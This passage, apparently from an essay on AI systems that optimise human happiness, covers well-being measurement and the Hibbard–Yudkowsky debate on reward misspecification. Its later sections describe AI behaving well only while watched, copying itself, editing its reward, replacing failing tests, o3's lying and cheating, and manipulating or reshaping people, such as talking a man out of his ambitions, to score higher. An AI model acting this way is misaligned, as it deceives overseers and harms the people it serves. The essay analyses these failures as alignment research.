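- t is the current round, and each sum (Σ) runs over every round j from the first to the current one.
- CRⱼ is the certain reward, if the player took it in round j, and otherwise 0.
- EVⱼ is the expected value of the gamble, meaning its average result, if the player chose it, and otherwise 0.
- RPEⱼ is the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its expected value. It is 0 if the player took the certain amount.
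- w₀ is the player's baseline, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly each kind of event affects happiness.
- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older rounds count for less. It looks backwards, unlike the γ that discounts a machine's future rewards.

Suppose a player's baseline happiness is 50, γ is 0.6, and the weights per pound are 5 for certain rewards, 4 for expected value and 8 for prediction error. In the first round she takes a gamble with equal chances of £2 and nothing, which has an expected value of £1. If she wins, the prediction error is +£1 and her happiness is 50 + 4 + 8 = 62. If she loses, the error is −£1 and her happiness is 50 + 4 − 8 = 46. A certain £2 would have brought her to 50 + 10 = 60, slightly less than winning the same amount by gambling. Her 12-point gain from a win falls to 7.2 points after one uneventful round and to about 1 after five.

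The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Rutledge and colleagues found. All three weights were positive on average, and expected value weighed less than prediction error. The formula accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical player's ratings. The players' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, yet they were no happier at the end than at the start. The pattern held among 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones. FORRT, an online atlas of replications, also lists a successful preregistered replication from 2021.

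The formula may not apply unchanged to other situations. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed errors in predicting the probability, which players needed to learn, but not errors in predicting the amount. Still, in both studies momentary happiness depended heavily on expectations, so it is a misleading guide to how well someone is doing overall. It falls when a rich man gets slightly less than he expected and rises when a poor man gets slightly more.

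### Raising the score by lowering expectations

If happiness depends on the gap between results and expectations, a machine can widen the gap by making people expect less. Suppose the player's gamble still has equal chances of £2 and nothing, but a machine convinces her that her chance of winning is only 1 in 4. With the same weights as before, the formula gives:

| Chance she believes she has | While she waits | After winning £2 | After winning nothing |
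|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 54 | 62 | 46 |
| 1 in 4 | 52 | 64 | 48 |

The lie lowers her happiness by two points while she waits and raises it by two points afterwards, whether she wins or loses. A machine that collected her happiness ratings throughout the game would record both effects, but one that collected them only after the result would learn that the lie makes her happier.

Rutledge and colleagues give the example of a flight that will be an hour late. If the airline first announces a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, their model predicts that learning the delay is only an hour will leave the average passenger happier overall than no delay would have. With the invented weights, and an hour of delay counted as a loss of £1, the expected delay subtracts 12 points and the good surprise adds 16. They note that lower expectations make people less happy until the result arrives, which limits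 the benefit, and that frightening passengers might harm the airline in other ways.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took the idea further. They set aside whether an artificial agent feels anything, and defined its happiness at each step as

happiness = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V is the total future reward it expected before the step, and V′ is the total it expects afterwards, with both totals discounted by the discount factor γ. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the temporal difference error, and many systems use it to correct their estimates. The kitchen speaker's program uses a simple version, reward minus old estimate. If its estimate for jazz is 0.4 and it gets a smile worth 1, its happiness by this definition is 0.6.

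Daswani and Leike divide happiness in this sense into "payout", which is how much the reward exceeds what the agent expected, and "good news", which is how much the agent's view of its future improves. In their example, a passenger named Mary gets a free drink just before she hears that the plane's engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but the news is terrible, so she is unhappy. If she had been certain from the start that the plane would crash, the announcement would change little and she would be happy about the drink.

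They also proved that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because its good and bad luck average out. This fits the finding that people often return to their usual level of happiness after good and bad events, but it makes this measure an odd target. People with reliably wonderful lives and people with reliably wretched ones would both score about zero once they were used to them.

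An agent can escape this result by always expecting too little. Suppose every reward lies between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The worst possible future is then worth −1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −10. An agent that always expected −11 would have a happiness of r − 9.9 + 11 = r + 1.1 at every step, which is positive even when r is −1.

Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent would not do anything sensible, because pessimism discourages exploration. In one example, an agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0, or accept a reward of −1 once to reach a place where it gets 2 at every step. The pessimistic agent stays put, and its happiness remains at zero. A more optimistic agent is unhappy for one step, then happy until it learns to expect the better rewards. Similarly, people with low expectations may be pleasantly surprised more often but apply for fewer jobs.

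It is unclear how well this definition describes people. Daswani and Leike tested it on the phone data, where its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with players' ratings, compared with 0.60 for the model from Rutledge and colleagues and 0.59 for a model that ignored expectations and added up recent rewards. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected rewards were close to zero, which made reward and surprise nearly the same. Rutledge and colleagues have better evidence from a laboratory version that hid the results of some gambles. Choosing a promising gamble made players happier even if they never learned how it turned out, and when they did learn, a higher expected value made them less happy with the same prize.

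### Life-satisfaction questions

Answers to life-satisfaction questions should depend less on what happened in the last few minutes. But people have to decide for themselves what to include when they judge their lives. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers make inconsistent assumptions about these answers, including what period of life they cover and whether people are thinking only of themselves or also of their families. These assumptions sometimes differed between papers that used the same dataset.

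People also use the same rating scale differently. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) asked 3,358 online respondents to rate their well-being from 0 to 100. It also included calibration questions that should have the same answer for everybody, such as how dark a circle is. If someone rates the circles lower than other people do, they probably also rate their well-being lower than people who are equally satisfied with life.

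The researchers found that two quantities describe fairly well how each person uses the scale. A shifter moves all the person's answers up or down, and a stretcher spreads them out or squeezes them together. For example, a man whose answers stay half as far from the middle of the scale as the average respondent's would say 70 where the average respondent would say 90, and 30 instead of 10. Comparing his answers only with his own earlier ones would remove a constant shift, but an improvement in his life would still look half as large as the same improvement in the average respondent's.

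After Benjamin and colleagues accounted for these habits and for random errors, the variance in well-being across people fell by more than half. Much of the apparent inequality in happiness therefore came from how people answered the questions. A machine that followed Hibbard's proposal to give priority to the least happy would partly be helping people who prefer low numbers. The adjustment also works better for groups than for individuals. A machine that serves individuals needs an estimate for each person, and with a realistic number of calibration questions those estimates are noisy and biased.

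The steps on a scale may also represent unequal changes in satisfaction. Suppose a machine can raise either ten people from 7 to 8 or four people from 2 to 4. The first option adds ten points and the second adds eight. But if a step near the bottom of the scale represents 30% more change than a step near the top, the second option is worth 10.4 and the machine should choose it.

In experiments for *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found that people's use of scales departs only mildly from equal steps. They then re-analysed results from more than 80 economics papers and found that departures of that size could reverse the sign of about a fifth of the well-being results. The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable than their signs. For example, the amount of income that would make up for unemployment could vary by a factor of about ten.

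Researchers can be fairly confident from surveys about whether unemployment makes people less satisfied, but surveys give poor estimates of how much a job or money would help someone. An AI that has to choose between finding someone a job and giving them money needs those estimates.

Life satisfaction also changes slowly. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out that AI systems may go through many rounds of optimization before anyone's well-being noticeably changes, and that it's difficult to trace a change to a particular feature of a system. If a woman's rating rises from 6 to 7 over a year in which she moved house, recovered from an illness and used a new AI assistant, the assistant's developers can't tell from her answer how much the assistant contributed. They could compare many users with many non-users, but this would mainly show the average effect.

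### Predictions of how people would feel

A system that predicts people's feelings could avoid some of the waiting and reject a harmful action before anyone suffers from it. Hibbard's simulator would need such predictions. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether video models could make them for short clips. Online workers watched 61,046 silent clips, averaging about 14 seconds each. About 13 workers per clip chose from 27 emotions, such as amusement, awe and awkwardness, and rated how strongly they had felt each one they chose.

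The best model's top guess was among the three strongest emotions for 68.9% of the test clips, compared with 35.7% for always guessing amusement. In a second task, models predicted which of two clips people found more pleasant, and the best one was right 86.7% of the time. It put lists of three or four clips in exactly the right order 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Video models have improved a great deal since 2022, so current systems could probably do better.

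A more accurate model would still be limited by its data. For the pleasantness task, nine workers compared each pair of clips, and Mazeika and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least eight agreed. This suits a test that needs clear answers, but it removes the cases in which people's feelings differ, so a model with a perfect score might still be unable to predict those cases. The researchers warn that their workers may not represent different cultures, and they discourage using the data in deployed systems.

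The predictions are also about how people feel while watching something, which can be a bad guide to whether they should see it. Footage of a famine is unpleasant, so a machine that chose Dana's news by predicted pleasantness would show her football instead. She might agree that she enjoyed the evening more and still object to the choice.

### The experience machine

Even a perfect measure of feelings would not settle whether a high-scoring life was a good one. Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a machine that could give people any experience they liked by stimulating their brains. A man would choose his experiences beforehand, then float in a tank, believing that he was really writing a great novel or making a friend. Other people could plug in too, so he would not need to stay outside to look after them.

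If only the quality of people's experiences mattered to their well-being, it seems they should plug into Nozick's experience machine whenever it offers better experiences than their lives do. Nozick expected most people to refuse and thought they would have good reasons. People want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person and to be in touch with a reality that other people didn't design.

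Hedonists have several replies. One is that people refuse because they fail to imagine the case as described and worry that the machine will break down. Another is that a person can want something that does not make their own life go better. A woman who refuses because she wants to achieve something real may be giving up some of her own well-being for it, as a soldier might for his country. Hedonists can also explain the preference for reality as a useful habit. In ordinary life, ignoring reality soon harms people, so they learn to value it for itself even if only its effects on their experience matter.

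People may also refuse to enter an experience machine because they prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine and could either stay or return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half wanted to stay. When he told them they were really prisoners, most wanted to stay. When he told them they were really rich artists in Monaco, only about half wanted to leave.

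The philosopher Dan Weijers later asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. This setup removes most of the effect of preferring what is familiar. A large majority had refused Nozick's original offer, but slightly more than half chose the machine for the stranger.

These studies weaken Nozick's argument, because attachment to the status quo evidently explains part of people's refusal to enter the machine, but they do little to support hedonism. The students who turned down Monaco were apparently willing to give up a more pleasant life to keep their own friends and plans, even after learning that these were artificial. Many of Weijers's respondents still chose reality for the stranger. People seem to disagree about how much reality matters, and a happiness signal can't settle the disagreement, because anyone inside a good enough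 machine would look and feel happy.

### What people choose and what would make them happier

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones compared more ordinary choices with expected happiness in several surveys, including the one that offered a well-paid job with little sleep. They questioned 2,699 people: a convenience sample of 1,066 adults, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and 633 students. In about 83% of cases, people said they would choose the option they expected to give them greater well-being. Expected happiness is therefore a useful guide to what people want, but an AI that relied on it would still go against their stated choice about one time in six.

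Since these choices were hypothetical, the same economists also studied a real one. In a 2014 paper, they surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training programmes to the national system that assigns places. The students also said how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be in each programme. Their submitted rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between features of the programmes, such as prestige, than these expectations did. Expected life satisfaction matched the students' choices more closely than expected happiness did, which gives some support to Hibbard's switch from happiness to life satisfaction.

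A designer who accepts the hedonist reply that the students were wrong to care about prestige for its own sake is correcting people's values instead of learning them. The reply may still be true of some students.

### Human reward functions as a target

A designer might hope to do better by using the human reward function, which Butlin assesses. It underlies both choices and feelings, and it teaches people to value things. The function describes a person's innate tendency to treat some things as good and others as bad when learning. It does not include ice cream, sports or particular friends, because people have to learn to value them.

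Butlin compares a life with high reward against a list of goods that philosophers have proposed: pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of abilities. The last three are the most likely to be missing from such a life. But there is evidence that learning is rewarding, and Butlin points out that people also seem naturally motivated to play and achieve goals, so a high-reward life might include achievement too. The case that it would include virtue looks weaker, because people can have plenty of food, company and new skills while treating strangers badly.

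One of Butlin's reasons for pessimism is that humans may not have a single reward function. Psychologists widely accept that people learn values through several systems in the brain, and these may respond to different rewards. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people come to value things, in which case there would be no reward function for a machine to find. Another reason is that nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same thing, a life in Nozick's experience machine would score very highly, but this doesn't follow if pleasure is only one kind of reward or only a signal of it.

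In a standard reinforcement learning problem, the agent receives its reward from outside. Humans and other animals instead produce the reward signal in their own brains, after working out how rewarding a situation is from what they perceive. Direct brain stimulation could therefore produce a high-reward life with nothing good in it.

This also casts doubt on the optimistic part of Butlin's assessment, which depends on people getting high social reward only from real friendships. If the brain infers friendship from attention, warmth and shared jokes, a companion that imitated these well enough would produce the same reward as a friend, and training a machine to increase that reward would not teach it to favor the friend over the imitation.

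## Whether a machine would learn the right idea of happiness

Even if faces and voices showed exactly how people feel, a machine would still have to work out from a limited number of examples what it was supposed to promote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought Hibbard's machine would get this disastrously wrong. The two argued about it on mailing lists in 2003 and 2006, and Yudkowsky developed his side in a 2008 essay. Nobody could build the machines they had in mind, but language models now provide evidence on some of the points they disputed.

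### The messages of 2003 and 2006

The argument began when Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one rule specific enough to enforce, and Hibbard replied that AI would probably be unsafe without regulation. Yudkowsky then attacked the idea of defining happiness by facial expressions, voices and body language, which experts in human behaviour would train a system to recognise. He wrote that a euphoria drug and the tiny mannequins would both satisfy that definition. He added that the machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people.

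Hibbard also gave an example from his own life. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's objection would count against any goal defined by things a machine can observe, and that designers can interpret a goal without such a definition however they like.

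The second point is good, but the example is less convincing. Hibbard presumably wanted his wife to be happy, and enjoyed the sound partly because it was a sign that she was. A machine whose only reward is the sound has no such reason to reject the tape.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted Hibbard's 2001 column and asked whether a superintelligent machine of this kind would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human. Since smiley faces don't fool people, he argued, they would not fool the machine. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face.

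Yudkowsky thought this misunderstood how such a machine gets its goal. In the same thread, he wrote "The AI *is* the code" (Yudkowsky, 2006), and training produces that code. Nobody gives the machine a description of happiness and asks whether the description is what they meant. While the machine is too weak to fill the galaxy with smiley faces, its programmers have no chance to correct it for doing so. Once it is strong enough, their frowns count for little against a vast number of smiles.

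Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to decide whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He also asked him to test the prediction against Hibbard's best design. In that design, the machine recognises people's emotions as accurately as any human, keeps relearning how to do so, gives unhappiness extra weight and models what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The comparison was dismissive, because several of the refinements fix real problems, but none addresses the problem he had raised.

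In the same reply, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling human. It could also tell apart two photographs of the same woman smiling, taken from slightly different angles, because their pixels differ, yet both should count as smiles. Being able to tell two pictures apart is therefore not enough to decide which of them counts as happiness. That decision also requires a standard, which the pictures do not contain.

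Yudkowsky illustrated this with a well-known story about a neural network that the US Army trained to detect camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the researchers' photographs but failed in the Army's own tests. All the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source, and the story may be false. He used it to argue that the network's mistake lay only in the difference between what it learned and what the researchers wanted. If they had wanted to detect cloudy days and the network had learned to detect tanks, that would have looked equally stupid to them.

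Hibbard answered this too, arguing that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand one another, and agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He reasoned that if a machine is rewarded when its classifications agree with people's, a sufficiently intelligent one will learn to classify as they do. In his 2004 design, one set of learning processes was rewarded when people agreed with its judgements about who was human and who was happy, and another was rewarded for making people happy, as judged by the first.

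This is Hibbard's best reply, because people can supply the missing standard and keep supplying it as new cases arise. But the machine must then recognise agreement, which raises the same question of whether it would learn the right idea. Consensus can correct the machine about a case that people have seen and judged freely. It is much less useful if the machine can produce the signs of agreement itself, as in Yudkowsky's imagined example of tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

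### "Magical Categories"

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky made the objection more general, starting from the number of concepts that fit a given set of examples. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures made of four pixels, each black or white. A concept, such as "smile", sorts each picture into yes or no, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, each of the other six could still be a yes or a no, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit the labels. The teacher would have to label all 16 pictures to leave only one concept.

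Yudkowsky gives the example of a black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high. The number of possible pictures has almost 20,000 digits, and the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the number of pictures. No teacher could label more than a tiny fraction of the pictures, so what the machine learns depends heavily on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit the examples equally well.

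This argument alone can't show that happiness is hard to learn, because it applies just as well to cats, which machines have learned to recognise from a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. Their inductive biases evidently suit many of the categories people use. Yudkowsky therefore needs another reason to expect happiness to be harder, and he points to how people draw the boundary around it.

He argued that what counts as a smile depends partly on people's values and on their purpose in asking. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone telling a superintelligence to produce smiles would not want a painted one to count. New technology can also create cases that nobody considered when labelling the training examples. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not learn whether it is murder to switch off life support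 for a woman with severe brain damage, because no ancient Greek was ever on life support.

These gaps would matter less if the machine stayed close to familiar cases, but a powerful optimizer can score higher by leaving them. To show why, *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes possible worlds by the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size and their average moral worth. In human history, almost all such objects have been people of roughly the same size. But a machine rewarded only for the number will let size and moral worth fall as far as they can if this makes room for more objects. The material in one 70-kilogram person is enough for 70 million smiling figures weighing a milligram each. Soares identifies this as the error that Hibbard conceded in 2012.

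A designer could forbid the figures and then drugs, but the machine would look for the nearest method still allowed. Soares suggested that it should instead identify what its examples leave unclear and ask about it. This is also difficult, because the machine might ask about irrelevant details first. He imagined one that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest.

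Yudkowsky added that a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough either, since a machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

### Three claims in one argument

The participants often talked past each other because they were discussing several claims at once:

- **Representation:** the machine's model of the world contains something close to what people mean by happiness.
- **Reward:** the machine's reward is highest when people are happy in that sense, and not when something else merely resembles it.
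- **Pursuit:** the trained machine tries to bring about happiness in that sense, including in situations unlike its training.

Hibbard's point about accurate recognition supports the claim about representation, while Yudkowsky's smiley-face example mainly counts against the claim about reward. Separating the two claims removes the contradiction Hibbard complained of, because a machine could know that smiley faces are not happy people and still get its reward from the faces. Soares compared this to people using contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

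#### Representing happiness

Modern AI supports Hibbard's claim that a machine could represent human happiness correctly. Any leading language model can explain why a galaxy of molecular smiley faces contains no happy people, and discuss the tired mother who rates her life nine out of ten. These models learned to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, which Hibbard's first step did not use.

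*Magical Categories* was too pessimistic about what networks could learn. It mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at chess by training a network on games against itself, although it also used search. Happiness is still harder to learn than chess in one respect, because nobody has rules that determine whether a person is happy in the way the rules of chess determine who has won.

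#### Putting the representation into the reward

It is less clear whether designers can turn such a model's understanding into a reward. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about this. The value identification problem is to obtain a function that rates how good any outcome is, and Barnett thought it should be enough for its ratings to be about as good as an ordinary person's judgments. A machine that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide such a function, because it might lie or not answer. But GPT-4 generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what users meant, so Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

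Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Barnett's summary, they responded that they had always expected AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Barnett agreed that they had never predicted that AI would fail to understand, but he thought they had also expected the values to be hard to specify. As evidence, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares presented Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI.

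The texts partly support both sides. Soares's 2015 paper says that a machine that could work out what people intended would not necessarily act on those intentions. But *Magical Categories* says that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning how to communicate boundaries that training examples can't fully convey. That problem looks easier now than it did in 2008.

One MIRI researcher acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be this good at language before it could match humans in general science. Designers therefore have a model that understands a good deal about happiness while they can still choose what to train it, or another system, to do. This timing matters because even a superintelligence that understood happiness perfectly would be of little use to its designers if they could no longer change its goals.

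The model has to be more reliable to serve as a judge than to give an opinion. Suppose that in every million plans it sees, it wrongly approves one terrible plan. Someone who shows it a few hundred ordinary plans will probably never see a mistake. A machine that searches through a billion plans will find about a thousand of these mistakes, and will choose one if it scores higher than every good plan. So a judge as reliable as an average person may be good enough for advice but not for a reward that a powerful system maximises. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, which seems fair as a reading of MIRI's old examples but doesn't make the search any safer.

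The labels used to train a judge can also be systematically wrong. If people label videos by whether someone looks happy, the judge will predict their labels most accurately by predicting what looks happy to them, including their mistakes. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives a similar example, in which somebody asks a very capable AI for a plan to make superintelligence safe. If the AI's goal is to please people with its answer, it will try to write a convincing plan, which may not be correct.

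#### Pursuing what the reward was for

Even a good reward may not produce a machine with the right goal. In his criticism of Silver and Sutton, Byrnes distinguished two ways training can fail. One is specification gaming, in which the reward function gives a high reward for behaviour the programmer did not want, or a low reward for behaviour the programmer did. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI learned to collect points by driving in circles instead of finishing the course. A system rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can also replace the tests with ones that always pass.

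Goal misgeneralization happens when a machine learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it elsewhere. It can occur even if the reward function is right, because many machines plan using a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow, instead of the reward function itself. The kitchen speaker's program chooses music this way, and learns only after breakfast whether its estimates were right. A wrong estimate for birdsong spoils one morning. But if a more capable system overestimates the value of copying itself to another computer, or of editing its own reward function, the correction may come too late to prevent harm.

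Byrnes's clearest example is that many people avoid addictive drugs, which would score highly on the brain's reward function, because they do not want to become addicts. Some alcoholics even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, changing their own rewards to suit what they want. Most people would call this wise, but a programmer who had written the reward function would be alarmed that the learner had acquired its own goal and was protecting it.

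A machine trained on signals of human happiness could fail in two ways. It could exploit how its reward function measures distress, for example by altering people so that they stop showing it. Even if the reward is accurate, the machine could learn a different goal, such as "people thank me", which matches happiness only as long as people are free to withhold their thanks.

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a network keeps adjusting the reward based on the user's feedback. Byrnes imagined it setting how much each of 100 signals, such as body weight and company profits, counts toward the reward. He argued that if every combination would lead a powerful machine to do something dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them would not help. He called the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He gave examples of dangerous results but did not prove that every combination is bad. Still, a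 designer who relies on the network would need a reason to think that some combinations are safe.

Rewarding only short-term results might help. A machine that cares only about the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to seize resources for later. Byrnes considers this too limiting for very capable AI. It would also rule out the long-term view that Hibbard wanted, in which the machine accepts that someone is unhappy learning fractions now for the sake of a good career later.

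Developers usually deal with both failures by watching what a system does, turning it off if it misbehaves and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work well until a system can foresee being corrected. A capable system with the wrong goal would then have a reason to behave well while people were watching, much as Yudkowsky warned in 2003.

Byrnes is less pessimistic about language models. They first learn to imitate human writing, so their kindness can come from the kindness in that writing. He wrote in 2025 that when such a model seems nice, this is some evidence that it is. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't start by imitating human writing, and will learn kindness for its own sake only if the reward makes it do so. Ordinary incentives to cooperate would teach it to cooperate only when that benefits it.

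This difference matters less as language models get more reinforcement learning. Byrnes already saw small but increasing amounts of ruthless behaviour in models that developers had trained by reinforcement to reason through problems. He expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model soon, since they could penalise lying and cheating as easily as wrong answers, but cheating has been more persistent than he expected. This shows that a model can understand an instruction and still pursue whatever training rewarded, though it doesn't show that these models have terrible hidden goals.

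### Attaching value to "human flourishing"

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, Byrnes (2023) had himself proposed using what a machine already understands. The plan was for AI that learns as the brain does, by reinforcement learning with a model of the world. He started with the example of a person who hears their greatest hero say that the moon is wonderful. If the remark makes a deep enough impression, the person will be drawn to anything to do with the moon, from moon-themed trading cards to a career as an astronaut, and will be appalled by a villain's plan to blow it up.

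In Byrnes's simplified account, a thought has several parts, and its appeal is a weighted average of the values that the brain attaches to them. Engineers might do the same thing to a machine deliberately:

1. They train the machine until it understands human language and so has a concept of human flourishing.
2. They find the pattern of activity in its network that represents this concept, for instance by recording what becomes active when somebody in a video says the words.
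3. They check, by studying when the pattern occurs and what it connects to, that it really represents flourishing.
4. They edit the value function so that the pattern has a very high value and everything else has a value of zero.

Suppose the concept of flourishing gets a value of 100 and makes up half of the machine's thought about opening a clinic. That thought then scores 50, while a thought about making paperclips scores 0. The plan sets the machine's goal directly and relies on its representation of flourishing, so nobody has to design a happiness signal that produces the goal through training.

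Byrnes chose flourishing partly because people can recognise it in real situations. He had considered coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to aim AI at what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. But he had no idea what such a volition would look like, so he doubted a machine could match plans against it.

Byrnes thinks the machine would not deceive itself into believing that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge the plan to do so by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon does not stick a paper circle to the ceiling and arrange to believe that it is the moon. This answer is reasonable if the machine has the right concept of flourishing to begin with. If its concept already included imitations of flourishing, it would not see the plan as deception.

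He found several other objections harder to answer:

- The engineers may pick out the wrong pattern, such as one for people saying "human flourishing" in a video.
- A machine that values nothing else might neglect to charge its battery. It could learn to value such useful steps, but it might then come to care about them more than about flourishing.
- The machine must understand flourishing before the engineers edit its values, but must not yet be able to resist or deceive them. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether there would be one.
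- The concept may come apart as the machine learns more. It might, for example, stop people from changing their bodies because the result no longer matched its idea of a human.

The last objection returns to Yudkowsky's point about boundaries. A concept learned from human writing will cover ordinary lives well, but writers have not settled what flourishing would mean for a mind running on a computer. Under this plan, the machine will settle that question in a way nobody controls.

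Byrnes claimed only that he had no strong reason to think the plan would fail and no better idea. He has since become more doubtful. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he wrote that the plan had severe problems, and that he particularly disliked how it fitted with a machine that keeps learning and meets new situations. His main alternative was to give AI a reward function based on human social instincts, since these have produced at least some kind and wise people. But he worried that those instincts might have good effects only in beings that live at human speed among others of roughly equal power.

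## Changing people so that they score as happier

In a note of September 2012, Hibbard conceded an error in his proposal. A machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction, he wrote, would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still denied that it would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, but thought that argument moot now that he had admitted the real error. The two failures are different, though Soares later treated them as one. The smiling figures are not happy, so a machine with the right idea of happiness would have no reason to make them, whereas the modified people really would be satisfied with their lives.

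### Why accurate measurement doesn't help

Suppose Martin, a retired bus driver, paints watercolours that every gallery turns down, and rates his life 5 out of 10. His assistant gets more reward the more satisfied he is, and can measure his satisfaction without error. It could spend a year helping him paint better and find a gallery, with a 20% chance of raising his rating to 8. Or it could talk him out of caring about galleries, with a 90% chance of raising it to 7. If his rating stays at 5 when a plan fails, the expected ratings are 5.6 and 6.8, so the assistant will choose to talk him out of caring.

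Better measurement would only make the assistant more confident in these figures. Martin's satisfaction depends on his standards as well as his circumstances, and his standards may be easier to change. A good friend might also tell him to forget about galleries, but the friend would presumably care whether this was good advice.

Hibbard traced the problem to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count more. It chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards.

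That total includes every reward, however the agent got it. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) warns that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human "teachers". Hutter considered this a general problem with any intelligence superior to ours. He was more hopeful that AIXI would avoid hacking its own reward feedback, as most people avoid hard drugs, because doing so would be unlikely to help it survive. This reason does little to protect the teachers, since manipulating them may not endanger the machine. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still lists manipulation among the questions to consider before letting an AIXI robot loose in society.

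*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that such agents will often work at cross-purposes to people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) draws the lesson that such an agent may alter its environment to increase its reward, whether or not this achieves anyone's goals. People are part of that environment, so the agent may alter them too. Recognising happiness accurately would address some of Hutter's worry, because a teacher who praises a machine out of fear isn't happy, and the machine would get no reward. It would not help in Martin's case, because his new contentment is real.

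Dewey's solution was a "value learner", an agent that starts out unsure which utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) to maximise and looks for evidence about it. The designers specify what counts as evidence. Changing Martin still benefits the agent if it is trying to satisfy whatever he wants at the time, but not if it is trying to learn what he wanted before it met him.

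Another approach is to cut the link between the reward and the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, designed a variant of AIXI that eventually learns, given a formal assumption, that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward, so it then has no incentive to shape that world. It is hard to see how this could work for a machine whose reward is human happiness, because that happiness is part of the outside world.

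### From flattery to replacement

Martin's assistant has gentler and more drastic options than talking him out of his ambition. They affect the four kinds of happiness differently:

| Method | Momentary happiness | Life satisfaction | Flourishing | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Rises | Probably rises | Suffers | Fails, since he wants to paint well |
| Lowered expectations | Falls, then rises | Probably rises | Often suffers | Fails his old wishes, meets his new ones |
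| A euphoric drug | Rises | Uncertain | Suffers | Fails, unless he wants the drug |
| Brain stimulation | Rises | Can rise | Suffers | Can meet wishes that it created |
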